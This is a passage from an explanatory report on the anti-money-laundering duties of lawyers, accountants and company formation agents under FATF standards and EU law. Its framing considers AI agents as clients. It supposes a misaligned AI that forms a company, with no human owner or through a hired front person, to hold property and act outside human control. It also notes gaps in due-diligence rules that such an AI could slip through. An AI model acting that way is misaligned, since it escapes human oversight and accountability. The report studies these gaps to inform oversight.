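# Lawyers, accountants and formation agents as anti-money-laundering gatekeepers against AI-run entities

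## Who the gatekeepers are and what an AI-run client looks like

Lawyers, notaries, accountants and company formation agents set up and maintain companies for their clients. In much of the world, the law also requires them to identify their clients and report those they suspect of handling criminal money. Legal writers call these professionals gatekeepers because they can refuse a service that a client needs. Their duties are part of the rules against money laundering, for which the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard.

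Those rules took shape when every client was a person or had people behind it. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction, can now write to a law firm, answer its questions and pay its fees. Whether the professional would notice, and would then have to act, depends on what the existing duties require and how well professionals carry them out.

### Laundering, and what a company adds to it

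The sole purpose of money laundering is to turn the proceeds of crime into cash or property that looks legitimate, according to *AML Awareness* (2019) by the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS. Lawyers call the crime that produced the money the predicate offence. Laundering is usually described in three stages. In placement, the money enters the financial system, for instance through a bank account. In layering, the launderer moves or disguises the money to distance it from the crime. The Law Society of NSW's *Overview of AML/CTF* gives the example of a payment into a solicitor's trust account, where a lawyer holds money for clients. In integration, the launderer spends the money on houses, luxury goods or more crime. Real schemes often don't follow these stages so neatly, and ICAS refers to "two or three phases". Its examples include a criminal adding cash to the honest takings of a car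 wash or tanning studio, and using a dummy invoice to explain a deposit.

A company is useful at any of these stages because the law treats it as a person, so it can hold a bank account, sign a contract and own a building in its own name. Someone who traces a payment to a company still has to find the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. That search takes longer if the shares belong to a second company abroad, or if the people on the register are nominees, who hold an office or shares on someone else's behalf.

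*Global Shell Games*, a study of the trade in anonymous companies by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, opens with a case that shows how far a nominee can hide an owner. In December 2009 Thai forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok. The manifest listed oil-drilling equipment, but the plane was carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. The company that had hired it, SP Trading, had a single director, a 28-year-old named Lu Zhang, who worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. She was also the director of scores of other companies. A New Zealand formation business, the GT Group, had been paying her fifteen dollars for each document she signed, and she apparently knew nothing about any weapons. New Zealand law at the time required the name of one director and let the real owners stay anonymous, so the company could be traced no further than her. A court convicted her on 74 counts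 of giving a false address and quickly discharged her. Everything else the GT Group had done was legal, and when the book went to press nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

Findley and colleagues say that shell companies, which have no staff or business of their own, are usually legitimate. They hold shares in other companies, limit their owners' liability, or give two partners in a joint venture neutral ground. But the researchers can find few if any honest business uses for a shell company whose owner nobody can trace.

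### What clients buy

A formation agent is a business that sets up companies for others. Legal texts call it a "trust and company service provider", and FATF's *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach for Trust & Company Service Providers (TSCPs)* (2019) defines it by its services. These can include forming companies, acting as director or company secretary (or finding someone who will), providing a registered office or postal address, and acting as trustee or nominee shareholder. The United Arab Emirates still uses nearly the same list in its *Supplemental Guidance for Trust and Company Service Providers 2026* (2026).

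Lawyers and accountants sell many of these services too. FATF observes that they make up most of the trade in some countries, while places with a lot of foreign business tend to have independent trust companies instead. Lawyers and accountants also offer services that a pure formation agent does not. An accountant prepares the company's books and files its tax returns. A lawyer drafts its contracts, handles its purchase of a building, and holds the purchase money until the sale closes. U4's *Professional enablers of illicit financial flows and high risk service and jurisdictions*, a briefing from an anti-corruption research centre, lists company formation, tax advice and real estate deals among the high-risk services.

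HMRC, the British tax authority, supervises many formation agents. It warns in *Understanding risks and taking action for Trust or Company Service Providers* that criminals can use nominee directors and shareholders to hide a company's beneficial owners. The same guidance mentions shelf companies, which are ready-made companies that a buyer can take over along with a British bank account. Nominee services and shelf companies are both sold openly, and an honest client may want either, so the order alone reveals little and the professional has to judge the client.

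The law tries to regulate that judgement. Tilahun (2020), in *Legal Professionals as Dirty Money Gatekeepers*, divides the duties into a relatively passive part and an active one. The passive part is client due diligence. The professional verifies the client's identity, identifies the beneficial owner, learns the purpose of the business relationship, and monitors it for as long as it lasts. The active part is cooperation with the state. The professional keeps records and, on suspecting that money comes from crime, sends a confidential suspicion report to the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives and analyses such reports. The professional must not tell the client about the report. For lawyers, these duties can conflict with professional privilege, which protects certain communications with clients from disclosure. How much of a lawyer's work privilege covers is one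 of the main points in dispute.

### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

The standard account of when a state should require private professionals to help enforce the law comes from Kraakman (1986). *Gatekeepers* asks when people should be liable for a wrong that they neither committed nor profited from but might have prevented. It singles out those who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Gilson (1990), in *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*, illustrates the idea with the securities lawyer. A business that wants to sell shares privately, without registering them with the American regulator, typically needs a lawyer's written opinion that the sale qualifies. If the lawyer declines to write it, the sale does not happen, which prevents the wrong without a prosecutor having to prove anything afterwards.

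The strategy has demanding preconditions. As Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, sets them out, Kraakman required that

- punishing the wrongdoer directly does not work well enough, for example because nobody can find the wrongdoer or because the wrongdoer has too little to lose;
- gatekeepers left to themselves have too little reason to refuse;
- gatekeepers can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost;
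- their refusal reliably prevents it.

The first two conditions explain why a state would want a legal duty. Where concern for their own reputation already leads professionals to turn bad clients away, a law adds only expense. Where it does not, the law has to give them a strong enough reason to refuse. The other two conditions determine whether the duty will achieve anything. As a working test, gatekeeping succeeds when professionals can detect misconduct at little expense, they lose more by helping than by refusing, and the client cannot easily turn to a laxer rival.

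Company formation does poorly on the last part of that test. Hu points out that wrongdoers can get round gatekeepers by dealing with the less vigilant or more corruptible among them, and the market for companies offers many to choose from. Even within one country, the incorporations that high-street and commercial law firms offer may not need a lawyer's sign-off, as Levi notes in *Lawyers as money laundering enablers*. Gilson adds the condition that clients must be willing to accept gatekeeping. Buyers of unregistered shares may well want a careful lawyer on the deal because the care protects them, but a client buying secrecy will pay for a lawyer who is less careful.

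Gatekeepers' incentives are also unreliable. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists the well-known weaknesses: gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, and when several work on one transaction, each may see only part of it. A new company can easily have a formation agent, an accountant and a bank, with nobody looking at the whole company.

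Most financial laws make a gatekeeper liable for knowingly or negligently taking part in a client's fraud. Gadinis and Mangels argue in *Collaborative Gatekeepers* that such laws reward professionals who keep their deniability. Anti-money-laundering law partly addresses this problem by requiring gatekeepers to report mere suspicion. Suspicion arises early, before the client becomes a valued one, and even someone who sees only part of the business can have it. A large firm can also give this job to a compliance department whose staff don't depend on that client's fees. This reasoning is persuasive for banks, the article's main subject, but less so for a three-person formation agency, where the owner may be the compliance department. A report also does less than a refusal, because it informs the authorities but doesn't by itself stop the client.

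### One request, three possible clients

Suppose a small formation agent receives an email asking for a new company, a registered address for it and a nominee director. The sender gives a name and proposes to pay the fees from a sale of cryptocurrency. Nothing in the email points to a crime. In an experiment, Findley and colleagues sent 7,456 similar emails asking for confidential incorporation to 3,771 firms in 181 countries, so such firms will recognise the approach. The same email could come from three very different clients.

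The sender may be working for a delegating owner. For example, a woman who designs furniture wants a company for her business and has told her AI agent to handle the paperwork, as she might ask a secretary to do. She owned the cryptocurrency, she will own the company, and she will come to the phone if the formation agent asks to speak to her. If asked for the beneficial owner, the AI agent can truthfully give her name.

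Or the client may have a front person, a man who lends his name and passport for a fee. The passport is genuine, but an AI agent decides what the company does and he goes along with it. His position resembles that of Lu Zhang, but the GT Group supplied Lu as a director, a role in which formation agents expect to find nominees. The front person presents himself as the owner, so due diligence meant to find a real person behind the company does find one, although he controls nothing.

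In the last version there is no human owner. An AI agent opened the correspondence, holds the cryptocurrency and intends to run the company. The name in the email is either invented or belongs to someone who has never heard of the matter. The company would have no beneficial owner, and the standard form has no option for recording that.

Only the last two would produce an AI-run entity, a company or similar legal body in which an AI agent actually makes the decisions. The furniture designer's company is an ordinary one that uses AI for clerical work, as long as she keeps making the decisions. But people who hand over their paperwork may gradually hand over their judgement too, and the line between a delegating owner and a front person is less clear in practice than in these examples.

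The version without a human owner is the one that matters for AI safety, because a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could use a company to hold property and make contracts while acting outside human control. A professional who has to ask who owns the company may be among the few people with both a chance and a legal duty to notice.

Kraakman's first condition also looks different when the client is an AI agent with no one behind it. Hu's list of wrongdoers whom direct punishment fails to deter includes those whom nobody can identify or locate, those who cannot weigh their own interests, and those with few assets to lose. Such an agent fits the first description, and no court can send it to prison. This makes the case for relying on gatekeepers stronger than it is for human launderers, though it may well be weaker when it comes to detection, because the checks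 were designed to find a person who is hiding and here there is no such person.

People disagree about what to do about this, and the older part of the argument has nothing to do with AI. FATF and the governments behind it hold that the law should require these professionals to check their clients and report the suspicious ones. Lawyers' associations reply that a lawyer who reports clients has become an informant, and that people need to be able to trust their lawyers. Tilahun describes their resistance as fiercer than that of any other profession. A third camp doubts that the duty changes much in practice, since a country can pass every rule and still have formation agents who ask for no identification. The newest proposal is to give AI-run companies their own legal form, with a supervisor, so that they don't need to borrow a human name. Several of these views are compatible. For instance,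 someone could think that the duties are right in principle, are mostly ignored in practice, and should not apply to a lawyer defending a client in court.

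## Why FATF wants professionals bound, and what its standards require

FATF's case for putting legal duties on these professionals starts from the fact that they see a company being set up and a bank does not. A bank sees the payments through a company's account, but by the time the account opens, the company already has an address, a director, a shareholder and papers that are in order. The lawyer or formation agent is involved earlier, when the client explains what the company is for, chooses the names for the register and perhaps asks for a second company to hold the shares of the first. If the arrangement makes no commercial sense, that professional has the best chance of noticing.

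FATF's *Horizontal Review of Gatekeepers’ Technical Compliance Related to Corruption* (2024) also argues that one professional's involvement can lead others to trust a client. A banker who meets a new company through a respectable law firm may assume that the firm has vetted the owner, and so may the next professional who deals with the company. If no law required the firm to do so, both may be relying on a check that nobody carried out. Gaps in the rules for lawyers can therefore weaken strict rules for banks.

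As evidence of the danger, FATF cites a World Bank and UN Office on Drugs and Crime review of 150 cases of high-level corruption, 128 of which involved shell companies. This is good evidence that corrupt officials use companies, but weak evidence of how often formation agents meet corrupt officials, because the review covered only known corruption cases.

The rest of the case concerns what happens after a crime. A lawyer who had to ask who owned a company and record the answer will find it harder to plead ignorance in court, and there will be a file for police abroad to request. These benefits don't depend on Kraakman's demanding condition that a gatekeeper's refusal must reliably prevent the wrong. Even if the client goes to a laxer firm, the first firm's records and any suspicion report remain.

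### From the G8 to the current text

The G7 set up FATF in 1989, and its first standards dealt mainly with banks. In October 1999 G8 ministers, meeting in Moscow to discuss organised crime, called on governments to consider how to involve the "gatekeepers" of the financial system, among them lawyers, accountants and company formation agents. In 2003 FATF extended its standards to these gatekeepers as part of a group it calls "designated non-financial businesses and professions", which also includes casinos, estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones. According to Tilahun, when FATF invited all these trades in 2007 to help write guidance, the lawyers first demanded separate treatment, and FATF agreed to give them their own guidance document.

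The current standards are *The FATF Recommendations*, which FATF (2012) adopted in February 2012 and has revised many times since, including in June 2026. They are addressed to countries, so a lawyer in Lisbon owes duties under Portuguese law, and Portugal answers to FATF for having and applying that law. FATF checks this through mutual evaluations, in which it reviews and grades one country at a time, and it can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public list for increased monitoring.

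Several of the amendments in FATF's published list affect company formation. In October 2021 FATF clarified that groups of professional firms need group-wide anti-laundering programmes. In March 2022 it tightened the rules on identifying who owns companies and defined nominees and the people who instruct them. In February 2025 it told countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. None of the listed amendments changes which services trigger the duties or removes the exception for privilege.

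### Which work triggers the duties

Recommendation 22 gives professionals the same duties of due diligence and record-keeping that banks have, but only for certain kinds of work. For lawyers, notaries and accountants, the duties begin when they prepare or carry out a client's transaction that involves

- buying or selling real estate;
- looking after the client's money, securities or other assets;
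- running the client's bank, savings or securities accounts;
- organising the contributions that pay for setting up or running a company;
- creating, operating or managing companies and trusts, or buying and selling businesses.

Formation agents have a separate list of the services described earlier, from forming companies to acting as a nominee shareholder. A business that only finds someone else to serve as director, trustee or nominee is also covered.

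The first list does not include defending someone in court or filling in tax returns. FATF explains that the second list applies to any business that sells the services on it, whatever licences the business holds. The email imagined earlier asked for a new company, an address and a nominee director, which are all on the second list.

### Checking the client

The due diligence requirements come from Recommendation 10, which FATF wrote for banks. A formation agent applying it must identify the client and verify the client's identity from reliable, independent documents or data. The agent must also identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable steps to verify that person's identity, until satisfied that it knows who the owner is. Finally, the agent must understand why the client wants the relationship and keep checking whether the client's business still fits that explanation.

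When the client is a company, the professional needs proof that it exists, its address, the rules that govern it and the names of its senior managers. The person emailing the professional is often not one of those managers. FATF therefore also requires the professional to identify anyone who claims to act for a client, verify that person's identity and verify that the client has authorised them.

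FATF's rule on representatives is written as if whoever acts for a client is a person with an identity to check. In the case of the furniture designer, a delegating owner, the formation agent could treat her AI agent as a tool, like her email program, and check her and her instructions directly. The formation agent could hardly treat the AI agent as her representative, because it has no identity documents to check. The rule doesn't mention software, so the professional has to decide how to apply it.

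Recommendation 10 also requires a professional who cannot complete the checks to refuse the client or transaction, end any existing relationship, and consider filing a suspicion report. The duty to refuse doesn't depend on proof of crime, so it applies even when the only problem is that a client will not identify an owner.

Countries can allow simpler checks on low-risk clients but must require closer checks on high-risk ones, and FATF publishes lists of warning signs to help professionals tell them apart. Professionals give extra scrutiny to politically exposed persons, meaning people who hold or have held a prominent public office, including asking where their wealth came from. They must keep each client's file for at least five years.

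Under FATF's standards, a professional may rely on checks that another regulated business has already made, but remains responsible for any mistakes in them. For example, an accountant who relies on a law firm's check of a company's owner must obtain the relevant information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents on request.

### The three-step search for an owner

A client can have several beneficial owners, and FATF's definition also includes a person for whom someone else carries out a transaction. Each must be a human being, so the search for them continues through any companies in between until it reaches people.

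The professional first looks for anyone with a controlling ownership interest. Countries may define that interest by a percentage of the shares, and since 2022 FATF has required a threshold no higher than 25%. If nobody passes the threshold, or the professional doubts that the person who does is the real owner, the next step is to look for someone who controls the company by other means. The professional records the senior managing official, the company's top manager, only if both steps find nobody.

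Suppose a company called Harbour Ltd asks an accountant to manage its affairs, in a country where anyone with more than 25% of a company counts as an owner. Northern Ltd holds 60% of Harbour and Southern Ltd holds the other 40%. Two people own Northern and two others own Southern. Multiplying the percentages along each chain gives each person's share of Harbour.

| Person | Stake in the company above Harbour | Resulting share of Harbour |
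|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% of Northern | 70% × 60% = 42% |
| Ben | 30% of Northern | 30% × 60% = 18% |
| Carla | 55% of Southern | 55% × 40% = 22% |
| Dev | 45% of Southern | 45% × 40% = 18% |

Only Anna passes 25%. Ben falls short, although his 30% of Northern would have made him an owner if Northern had been the client. Carla's share of Harbour comes to 22%, but her majority in Southern normally lets her decide how Southern votes its 40% of Harbour's shares. An accountant who only multiplied the percentages would miss her. FATF expects professionals to understand who controls a structure as well as who owns it, but the Recommendations don't prescribe one formula for such chains, so Carla's status depends on national law.

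Now suppose that three unrelated people own Northern in equal parts and two others own Southern in equal parts. Each of the five has 20% of Harbour, so the accountant finds nobody at the first step. The accountant then asks whether anyone controls Harbour in another way. One of the five may have a contract that lets him appoint most of the directors, or a lender with no shares may have the power to overrule the board. Either could be a beneficial owner. If there is no such person, the accountant records Harbour's managing director, Eva, as the senior managing official, which gives the authorities somebody to ask but doesn't make her an owner.

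The second step could expose a front person. If Anna holds 42% on paper but plainly knows nothing about the business, the accountant has reason to doubt that she is the real owner and must look for whoever is behind her. The 2022 nominee definitions help because under them a nominee director is never the beneficial owner. Being a director could not have made Lu Zhang, the Burger King cook in Auckland, a beneficial owner.

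These definitions fit less well when an AI agent gives the instructions. FATF defines a nominator, the party that instructs a nominee, as an individual or a legal person, and an AI agent is currently neither. It also cannot be a beneficial owner. If an AI agent made every decision for a company with no human owner, a professional could correctly find nobody at the first two steps of the search and record a manager's name at the last. That last step suits a company whose shares are spread among many small holders, but the file for a company that no human owned or controlled could look much the same.

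### Reporting without telling the client

Recommendation 23 extends banks' reporting duties to professionals, who must report promptly to the financial intelligence unit when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime or relate to terrorism. A professional who suspected nothing but should have is therefore also covered. The duty applies to transactions of any amount, including attempted ones, so a professional who turns a client away may still have to report. The suspicion must concern the funds, so a client's odd behaviour does not trigger the duty unless it gives reason to think the funds are criminal.

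The reporting duty is narrower for lawyers and accountants than for formation agents. It applies to lawyers and accountants only when they engage in a *financial* transaction for a client in one of their listed activities, but to formation agents when they engage in any transaction for a client in theirs. FATF strongly encourages countries to extend the duty to accountants' other work, including audits, but doesn't require it.

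Lawyers need not report information they obtained under professional privilege or secrecy, and the same exception applies to accountants acting as independent legal professionals. Each country decides how far the exception extends, but FATF expects it normally to cover what lawyers learn while working out a client's legal position, or while defending or representing the client in proceedings such as a trial or arbitration.

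Defence work is easy to place on one side of that line. Other work can be harder to place, because a client may ask in the same meeting whether a structure is lawful, which seems to be a request for legal advice, and for the lawyer to build it, which is a transaction. FATF maintains that countries can impose the duties without encroaching on privilege, and points out that most of its members have already imposed them on lawyers. That shows that a legislature can write an exception for privilege, but not that clients still speak to their lawyers as freely as before, which is part of what the lawyers' associations dispute.

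Countries may let lawyers send their reports to their professional body first, as long as that body cooperates with the financial intelligence unit. The law must protect professionals who report in good faith from liability for breaking confidence, even if no crime occurred.

It must also forbid them to tell the client that they are reporting, an offence known as tipping off. The ban can make ordinary due diligence awkward, since sudden, sharp questions may alert the client. If a professional suspects laundering and reasonably believes that more checks would alert the client, FATF allows them to stop checking and send the report instead. A lawyer who tries to talk a client out of an illegal plan does not break the ban.

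Professionals also need internal controls, including a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit of the whole system. These controls are poorly suited to a sole practitioner. FATF found that countries left out the audit more often than any other control, but says they can scale it down and give small firms the tools to do it.

### Who supervises the gatekeepers

Recommendation 28 requires each country to ensure that someone monitors whether professionals do all this. The supervisor can be a public authority or a self-regulatory body, such as a bar association, if that body can make its members comply. The supervisor must keep criminals and their associates from joining the profession or owning firms, and it needs penalties strong enough to deter violations.

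There are far more professionals than banks. FATF says they number in the hundreds of thousands or even millions in some countries. No supervisor can inspect them all, so FATF wants supervisors to concentrate on the riskiest. Where they don't, a risky firm can go years without an inspection. FATF also worries that professional bodies may have less capacity than governments to identify the riskiest firms.

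### What the 2024 review measured

By 2022 FATF had found that almost half of 120 countries it examined were failing to apply the required duties to gatekeepers. Its horizontal review of July 2024 then compared how its own members regulated lawyers, accountants, formation agents and estate agents. The review scored parts of three recommendations: due diligence, record-keeping and the rules for politically exposed persons from Recommendation 22; reporting of suspicious transactions, internal controls and the ban on tipping off from Recommendation 23; and the choice of a supervisor, the supervisor's powers and penalties, and whether supervision is based on risk from Recommendation 28.

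The average score was 74%, and more than half of the members scored above 80%. Luxembourg and Portugal reached 100%. Dondoli's *Horizontal Review indicates some jurisdictions are still lagging in gatekeeper compliance recommendations* reports scores of 0% for the United States, China and Australia, and 5% for South Korea. Israel, Brazil and Mexico also scored below 50%. These seven countries account for just over half of the world's economic output, so the average overstates the level of compliance a client would encounter worldwide.

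Average scores differed little between professions, at 77% for accountants, 74% for lawyers and 73% for formation agents. FATF therefore rejected the common belief that privilege leaves lawyers with far fewer rules. A country that regulates gatekeepers usually regulates all of them. Scores varied more between individual duties, with 80% for the ban on tipping off and only 68% for due diligence. Formation agents scored just 63% on due diligence, which matters because they sell nominees and addresses. Supervisors' powers scored lowest of all, at 60%.

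These figures cover only what each country's law says. FATF worked from documents, gave no formal ratings, left out each country's circumstances and did not test whether anyone obeyed the rules. Luxembourg's 100% score means that its law contained everything the review looked for, but a formation agent there might still accept a suspicious client. Similarly, some American lawyers may ask who their clients are, even though a 0% score means that the law did not impose the duties the review scored.

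The review may have done more to press countries to act than to measure their compliance. Of the 35 members with completed evaluations, 30 had taken further steps since their last assessment and sent FATF new material. The three members that FATF had put under increased monitoring during the previous round of evaluations, Iceland, South Africa and Türkiye, all scored 96% or more. FATF attributes these scores to the public listing. The explanation is plausible, since the plans these countries had to carry out included better supervision of gatekeepers. But there are only three cases, and the score rewards new legislation, which is what a government under pressure can deliver fastest.

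Two of the three countries at zero have since changed their laws. China's revised anti-money-laundering law, in force since January 2025, names law firms, notaries and accounting firms that handle certain kinds of transactions for clients. The United States has not extended the duties in this way. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that FATF's latest evaluation found the country falling short.

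Australia made the more complete change. When FATF published its scores, the government was still reviewing its rules, and Dondoli expected the professions to come under them in 2025. Parliament passed the law in late 2024, but the new duties began only on 1 July 2026. They apply to lawyers, conveyancers, accountants, formation agents, estate agents, and dealers in precious metals and stones. Australia defines the professional services by activity, so the same list applies to every provider. The list covers much the same company services as FATF's list for formation agents, along with selling shelf companies. AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit, supervises all these businesses.

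Australia's 0% score from 2024 therefore no longer describes its law. How Australian firms carry out their duties, which are five months old, is a separate matter, and Britain shows how far law and practice can differ. Britain scored 97% in the review, but its government has since decided to replace the system of supervision behind that score. More than twenty professional bodies have supervised lawyers and accountants, with HMRC covering many of the remaining firms, and the government plans to transfer this supervision to the financial regulator. *Unfinished Business*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, reports that the reform was on its way into legislation in September 2026. It describes making the new system work as the real test.

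## How European law turns the standards into duties

In the European Union, FATF's standards now take effect through the laws of 27 countries. From 10 July 2027, most of them will take effect through a single European law.

### From a directive to a regulation

The current rules come from Directive (EU) 2015/849, which the Union amended in 2018. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve and leaves each government to write its own, so a formation agent in Nicosia follows Cypriot law. The directive's requirements are already close to FATF's. Article 13 requires professionals to identify the client, the beneficial owner and anyone acting for the client. Article 14 requires them to turn away a client they cannot check, Article 33 requires them to report suspicions, and Article 39 forbids them to tell the client. eucrim's *The EU's New AML Single Rulebook Regulation* notes that the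 directive already covers lawyers and accountants. A firm that obeys the present law will therefore recognise most of the new regulation.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), legislators criticise a "fragmented approach along national lines" that had persisted through three decades of common rules. A regulation applies directly to professionals, in the same words across the EU. Of the two laws that accompany this one, Directive (EU) 2024/1640 covers national arrangements, such as supervisors and the central registers of beneficial owners, and Regulation (EU) 2024/1620 founded a European supervisor, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), in Frankfurt. In November 2026, International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) still gave 10 July 2027 as the starting date for the new rules.

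### Which professionals, and for which work

Article 3 of the new Regulation treats the professions differently. It covers auditors, external accountants and tax advisers for all their professional work, whereas FATF asks countries to cover accountants only for certain transactions. The same applies to anyone else, including lawyers, whose main business is tax advice.

The Regulation covers notaries and other lawyers when they act for a client in any financial or real estate transaction. It also covers them when they help to plan or carry out a transaction on a list much like FATF's, which ranges from buying property to creating and managing companies. The Union has added crypto-assets to the entries on managing clients' money and accounts. Because helping to plan is enough, a lawyer who designs a company structure has duties even if someone else does the filing.

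Formation agents are bound because of their trade, which Article 2(1)(11) defines as providing any one of the services FATF lists. When a professional is an employee, Article 15 puts the duties on the firm.

Article 19 then sets out when a professional must check a client. Checks are required at the start of a business relationship, meaning one that both sides expect to last or recur, and for any one-off transaction of €10,000 or more. A professional who takes part in creating a company, or helps to transfer ownership of an existing one, including a shelf company, must do the checks whatever the sum. Checks are also required at any time if the professional is suspicious, or doubts that the person they are dealing with is the client or someone the client has authorised.

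### Checking the client and the client's representative

For a human client, Article 22 requires full names, place and date of birth, nationality, usual address and, where they exist, identification and tax numbers. For a company, it requires the legal form, address, names of legal representatives, and names of any nominee directors or shareholders, marked as nominees. The professional can verify a client's identity with a passport or similar document, or with an electronic identity that meets European standards.

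Article 20(1)(i) carries over FATF's rule on representatives, and Article 22 requires the same details about a representative as about the client. It lists those details separately for natural persons, legal entities, trustees and other organisations with legal capacity. Software fits none of these categories, so the gap in FATF's rule remains, even though the Union adopted the new text in 2024, when chatbots were already common.

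The Regulation does cover AI as a tool for the professional. Under Article 76(5), a firm may let an AI system help decide whether to accept a client, but a human must take a meaningful part in that decision, and the client can ask for an explanation and contest it. Article 18 also forbids a firm to outsource the decision. A formation agency could automate much of its paperwork, but it would still need a person to look at each new client.

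Professionals must normally complete the checks before they start work. They can postpone verifying a low-risk client for up to 60 days, unless the client's information looks inconsistent or false. They must also understand the purpose of the relationship and, where necessary, find out where the money comes from (Article 25), and then monitor the relationship. Article 26 requires them to update a client's file at least every year for high-risk clients and at least every five years for the rest.

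Article 34 lists further measures to choose from when the risk is higher. A formation agent might ask how the owner became wealthy, require a senior manager's approval, or insist that the first payment come from a bank account in the client's own name. A client who has no bank account and offers to pay with the proceeds of cryptocurrency could struggle to meet that last requirement.

### Finding the owner

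The current directive treats a holding of more than 25% as a sign of ownership. Article 52 of the Regulation lowers the threshold to 25% or more, which covers the common case of four partners with equal shares. The Commission can set a lower threshold, normally no higher than 15%, for higher-risk kinds of company, and by July 2030 it must report on whether to lower the general threshold.

A larger change is that Article 51 makes the professional look for both owners and other controllers in every case, even after finding a shareholder with 60%. FATF has the professional look for owners first, and for other controllers only if that search fails or leaves doubts. Someone with no shares can control a company through a right to appoint most of the board, a veto attached to shares, or the power to decide how it distributes profits. Article 53 adds family ties, informal agreements and nominee arrangements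 as possible ways to control a company.

Article 54 also settles the Harbour Ltd example, where Carla's multiplied share was only 22% but she had a majority in Southern Ltd. When a chain has majority control at one level and a smaller stake at another, the beneficial owners include anyone who controls a company with at least 25% of Harbour, and anyone with at least 25% of a company that controls Harbour, regardless of their multiplied share. Control through shares means holding more than half of them.

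| Person | Multiplied share of Harbour | Beneficial owner under Article 54? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 42% | Yes | She controls Northern, which owns 60% of Harbour |
| Ben | 18% | Yes | He owns 30% of Northern, which controls Harbour |
| Carla | 22% | Yes | She controls Southern, which owns 40% of Harbour |
| Dev | 18% | No | He doesn't control Southern, and Southern doesn't control Harbour |

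Multiplying the shareholdings identified only Anna. It misses more owners if three people own Northern equally and two own Southern equally, so that each has 20% of Harbour. Northern's three owners are all beneficial owners, because each has a third of a company that controls Harbour. Southern's two owners each have exactly half of Southern, one share short of control, so they are not beneficial owners unless they have control by other means. An accountant who stopped at the 20% figures would have recorded Harbour's managing director, Eva, and missed the three beneficial owners.

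When the search finds no beneficial owner, the present directive allows a senior managing official to be treated as one. From July 2027, Article 22(2) of the Regulation will instead require the professional to record that no beneficial owner was found, and then to identify and verify all the senior managing officials. The company must also give a statement, with reasons, that it has no beneficial owner or could not determine one (Article 63). The new record is better than the old one because it no longer presents a manager as an owner.

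Professionals will have to compare what they learn with the central register of beneficial owners. If the two differ, Article 24 requires them to report the difference to the register within 14 days and say who they believe the owner is. They can first ask the client to correct a spelling mistake or an outdated entry. Under Article 66, nominees must tell the company whom they act for, and the company must pass this on to the register and to any professional checking the company. If a rule like this had applied in New Zealand, Lu Zhang would have had to name the people behind SP Trading, assuming she knew who they were.

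### Refusing and reporting

Article 21 follows FATF in requiring professionals who cannot complete their checks on a client to refuse or end the relationship and to consider filing a suspicion report. The firm keeps its record of the refusal for five years, so a supervisor can later ask why it refused a client, or why it has no refusals on file.

A professional who has to consider a report can still decide against making one, since a client who gives up on the forms may only be impatient. But if the failed checks do arouse suspicion, Article 69 requires a report, as it does when a client attempts and then abandons a suspicious transaction. The duty arises when the professional knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that "funds or activities" are the proceeds of crime or are linked to terrorist financing or criminal activity. FATF's wording refers only to funds. Because the Union's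 also covers activities, a suspicious plan may be reportable before any money has moved.

The professional must then hold the transaction. If the financial intelligence unit gives no contrary instruction within three working days of the report, the professional may go ahead after weighing the risks (Article 71). When the unit asks questions, the professional normally has five working days to answer. Article 72 protects good-faith reports, as FATF requires.

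Member states can let lawyers, notaries, accountants and tax advisers send their reports to a professional body. Article 70 obliges that body to forward them to the financial intelligence unit "promptly and unfiltered", so a bar association may not screen out reports it thinks weak. Formation agents don't have this option and report directly to the unit.

The reporting exemption for lawyers and the accounting professions closely matches FATF's exemption for privileged information and expressly covers advice on avoiding court proceedings. It does not apply if the professional takes part in money laundering, gives advice for the purpose of laundering, or knows that the client wants the advice for that purpose. A court may infer this knowledge from the circumstances. The Regulation applies the same three exceptions to predicate offences, so a lawyer who knowingly helps to plan the original fraud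 cannot rely on privilege either. Member states may remove the exemption for certain high-risk types of transaction. Lawyers' bodies have challenged the reporting duty in the European courts and could also object to this new power.

Article 73 bars a professional from telling the client, or almost anyone else, about a report or even the assessment that might lead to one. Colleagues in the same firm may discuss it, as may lawyers, accountants and banks involved in the same transaction. The ban also affects identity checks. Under Article 22, a professional must not ask for a manager's passport if doing so would reveal doubts about the client's account of its ownership, and must instead record the steps already taken.

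### Fines, and the authority in Frankfurt

Countries still largely set their own penalties, within European limits. Article 59 of the present directive requires them to set the maximum fine at no less than €1 million, or twice what the offender gained, for serious, repeated or systematic failures in due diligence, reporting, record-keeping or internal controls. Supervisors can impose far less. Directive 2024/1640 will govern fines under the new system, and by July 2026 AMLA had finished its draft standard on how to set them. Companies and nominees that break the rules on disclosing owners face separate national penalties under Article 68 of the Regulation.

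AMLA's direct supervision begins in 2028 and covers only high-risk financial businesses active in at least six member states, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Law firms, notaries and formation agents will keep their national supervisors, which in some countries are professional bodies overseen by a public authority.

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) influences these professions through rules and through pressure on their supervisors. Its founding law, European Union (2024) Regulation 2024/1620, tasks it with coordinating and overseeing the national supervisors. AMLA also drafts technical standards, which, as Mondaq explains, cannot change the Regulation but are legally binding once the Commission adopts them. In July 2026 it was still consulting on several items that a small firm will need, including a common format for suspicion reports, guidelines on monitoring clients,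 and a method for supervisors to rate the risk of businesses outside finance. Its guidelines on signs of suspicious behaviour are not due until 10 July 2027, the day the duties start.

### Checking identity at a distance

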